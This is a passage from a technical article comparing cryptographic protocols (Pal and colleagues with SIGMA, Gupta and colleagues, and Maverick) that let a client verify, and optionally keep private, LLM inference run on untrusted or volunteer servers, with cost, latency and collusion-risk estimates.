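The 1 percent limit also looks too optimistic. All real tokens carry the same pattern, so servers could copy the result for one position into the positions they skipped, and the predictor would probably accept the copies. The protocol does not reliably stop sabotage either. The predictor is a linear layer that turns 2,048 numbers into 100 scores, so a hidden state can change in at least 1,948 independent directions without affecting the scores. A server operator who has the predictor's parameters could use these directions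 to steer the next token.

Pal and colleagues combined the second protocol with SIGMA, the two-server system based on secret sharing. One pass of Llama-2-7B over 131 tokens took 22.1 seconds on an A100, while zkLLM took 369.7 seconds to produce a zero-knowledge proof for a 128-token prompt. They put the speedup at about 15 times, and it stayed near that for replies of up to 100 tokens. The client's check took 0.17 seconds, compared with 1.24 seconds for zkLLM.

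SIGMA's figures for an internet connection are hard to believe. With an assumed delay of 60 milliseconds, the same pass took only 0.1 seconds longer, which leaves time for one or two messages. Its servers have to exchange data repeatedly during every pass, so the figure probably omits most of that delay.

Newer proof systems are also faster than zkLLM. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token request to a much larger model, about as long as the SIGMA combination takes for four tokens, but Sable does not hide the text from the host.

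If all the servers pool their data, they can also find the sentinels and identify the noise, so both privacy and verification fail. Both fail with trusted hardware too if an attacker can read its protected memory. If the attacker can only forge the hardware's attestation, the client can still use the sentinels to check whether the right model ran.

### Two servers and a published check

In the two-server protocol of Gupta and colleagues, the client verifies the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. *Maverick* describes it as delegating matrix-vector products, which means that other machines do the large multiplications for the client. With two servers, a protocol of this type can work as follows for a hidden state $x$ and a public parameter matrix $W$:

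1. The client picks a random vector $r$ and sends $r$ to one server and $x - r$ to the other. Either vector alone looks random.
2. Each server multiplies its vector by $W$ as in ordinary inference.
3. The client checks both products and adds them, since $Wr + W(x - r) = Wx$.
4. The client computes the next nonlinear step itself and starts again with the next matrix.

This division of work would explain why Gupta and colleagues report no extra work for the servers, which don't have to run encrypted versions of softmax or normalisation.

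The published information has to support something like Freivalds' check, which tests whether $sy = ux$ for a claimed product $y = Wx$, using a secret vector $s$ and $u = sW$. The model's owner can't publish $s$ itself. A standard solution is to publish the powers $g^{s_i}$ and $g^{u_j}$ in a mathematical group where nobody has a practical way to recover the exponents. The client then tests whether

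$\prod_i (g^{s_i})^{y_i} = \prod_j (g^{u_j})^{x_j}$

which holds exactly when $sy = ux$, with the exponents calculated modulo the size of the group.

The description in *Maverick* fits a check of this kind. According to the paper, verification uses group operations, is secure only against attackers with limited computing power, and requires a trusted party to prepare it. If that party kept $s$ and gave it to a server, the server could get wrong products accepted. Someone the client trusts would also have to publish separate information for every modified or compressed version of a model.

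The client stores 179 MB for Llama 2-70B. The model's embedding table alone would take about 524 MB in 16-bit format, so the client probably gets its embeddings with the servers' help too.

Pal and colleagues measured 22 seconds per pass for Llama-2-7B with SIGMA. The speedup of 11 to 14 times that Gupta and colleagues report would reduce that to roughly two seconds, although the two tests may not be comparable.

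Communication over the internet would take much longer than that. If the client does all the nonlinear steps for Llama 2-70B's 80 blocks, the round trips take about 32 seconds per token, as with Concrete ML's division of work. At four bytes per value, the client would exchange about 44 MB per token with each server, which adds seven seconds at 100 Mbit/s.

### One server and no trusted setup

*Maverick* makes do with a single server. It also delegates the matrix products, but derives both the check and the masks from error-correcting codes.

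For the check, anyone can compute $Q = G^{\top}W$ from the public parameters, where $G$ is the code's matrix. When the server returns $y$ as the product of $W$ and $x$, the client picks a secret vector $e$ with 31 nonzero entries and tests whether

$(e^{\top}Q)\,x = e^{\top}(G^{\top}y)$

Because $e$ is mostly zeros, the client needs only a few rows of $Q$. As in Sable, the code spreads even a single wrong coordinate of $y$ over at least a share $\Delta$ of the encoded coordinates. If $e$ has $t$ nonzero entries and the client calculates modulo a prime $p$, it misses an error with a probability of at most

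$(1 - \Delta)^t + \frac{1}{p - 1}$

With $\Delta = 1/2$, $t = 31$ and a 31-bit prime, this probability is about one in a billion. Repeating the test with a new $e$ reduces it to less than one in $10^{18}$, however much computing power the server has. $Q$ contains no secrets, so no one has to keep anything from the preparation secret.

For privacy, the client masks $x$ much as Talaria does, but with $x' = G_x e_x$. Here $G_x$ is the matrix of a second code, and $e_x$ is a new secret vector with about 155 nonzero entries. The client computes $P = WG_x$ once in advance. It later uses $P$ to remove the mask from the server's result:

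$W(x + x') - Pe_x = Wx$

Computing $Pe_x$ takes little work because it combines only about 155 columns of $P$. The masks are not truly random, so privacy depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently distinguish them from random vectors. Cryptographers call this the dual learning-parity-with-noise assumption.

These masks require a lot of storage. In the benchmarks for single matrices, $P$ has eight times as many entries as $W$. At that ratio and four bytes per entry, a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 1 TB. *Maverick* calls client storage a key bottleneck.

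The developers tested the privacy mode inside one machine, with one H200 card as the trusted client and another as the server. The privacy mode generated 18 to 22 tokens per second with Qwen2.5-72B, 10 to 12 times as fast as MOSAIC, a similar system. However, its figures exclude the time spent preparing the masks, while MOSAIC's include it. MOSAIC also hides the model's parameters, which an open-weight network doesn't need, but it doesn't verify the results.

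*Maverick* is much more practical without privacy. In its verification-only mode, the server reads the prompt, runs the whole model and streams the result of every matrix product. The client recomputes the steps in between and checks the products. This takes one round trip for the whole request, whereas the privacy mode needs 257 round trips per token for Qwen3-32B.

A laptop without a separate graphics card received about eight verified tokens per second from Qwen3-32B, for which it stored 1.65 GB, and 7 to 15 from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. The laptop had a 1 Gbit/s connection. Each token requires 13.8 MB of data, so at 100 Mbit/s a token would take 1.1 seconds. The client also needs the products for every position of the prompt, so at that speed a 1,000-token prompt would take about 18 minutes to process before the reply could begin.

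### Using volunteers as the servers

No single volunteer would have to hold the whole model. In *Maverick*, and probably in the protocol of Gupta and colleagues, every matrix product is a separate job, so different hosts could store different matrices. The client would exchange data with each host directly instead of sending hidden states down a chain. It would also compute attention and keep the key-value cache itself, which becomes more demanding as a conversation gets longer. Even in the verification-only mode, the laptop's computation became the bottleneck after prompts of 2,048 tokens or more.

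A two-server protocol needs two hosts for every part of the model, so Llama 2-70B takes up 280 GB across the network instead of 140 GB. If the model is split into ten parts, an attacker who runs a tenth of the hosts has about a 10 percent chance of getting both hosts for at least one part, which is enough to recover hidden states and, from them, the text. If the attacker's machines are fast and get 30 percent of the jobs, the risk rises to 61 percent. A client could choose hosts from two organisations that are unlikely to cooperate, but it can't assume this about anonymous volunteers.

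| | Pal and colleagues, with SIGMA | Gupta and colleagues | *Maverick*, with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts that must not collude | The two servers | The two servers | None |
| Preparation the client must trust | Published logits and two trained modules | Verification data published with the weights | None that it can't check itself |
| What the client checks | Sentinels and noise patterns | The computed result | Every delegated product |
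| Main obstacle for volunteer hosting | Many exchanges between the servers | Collusion, and probably hundreds of round trips per token | Storage, and hundreds of round trips per token |

*Maverick* also removes the conflict between sending out copies and keeping the input private. Its check works on masked vectors, so the client could send the same masked input to three hosts, or give it to an auditor, without revealing the hidden state. Even if they all pooled their data, they would see only the masked vectors and the length and timing of the request.

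The problem with the privacy mode is its speed over the internet. For Qwen3-32B, 257 round trips of 100 milliseconds take almost 26 seconds per token. Sending about 30 MB of masked values at 100 Mbit/s brings the total to around 28 seconds, not counting the time to prepare the masks. When the test laptop ran the same model alone, reading the parameters from disk, it took close to an hour for 128 tokens, or also about 28 seconds per token. A desktop with a 16 GB graphics card took about five seconds per token. With hosts only 10 milliseconds away and a 1 Gbit/s connection, the privacy mode would take about three seconds per token, but a network of volunteers on several continents can't offer that.
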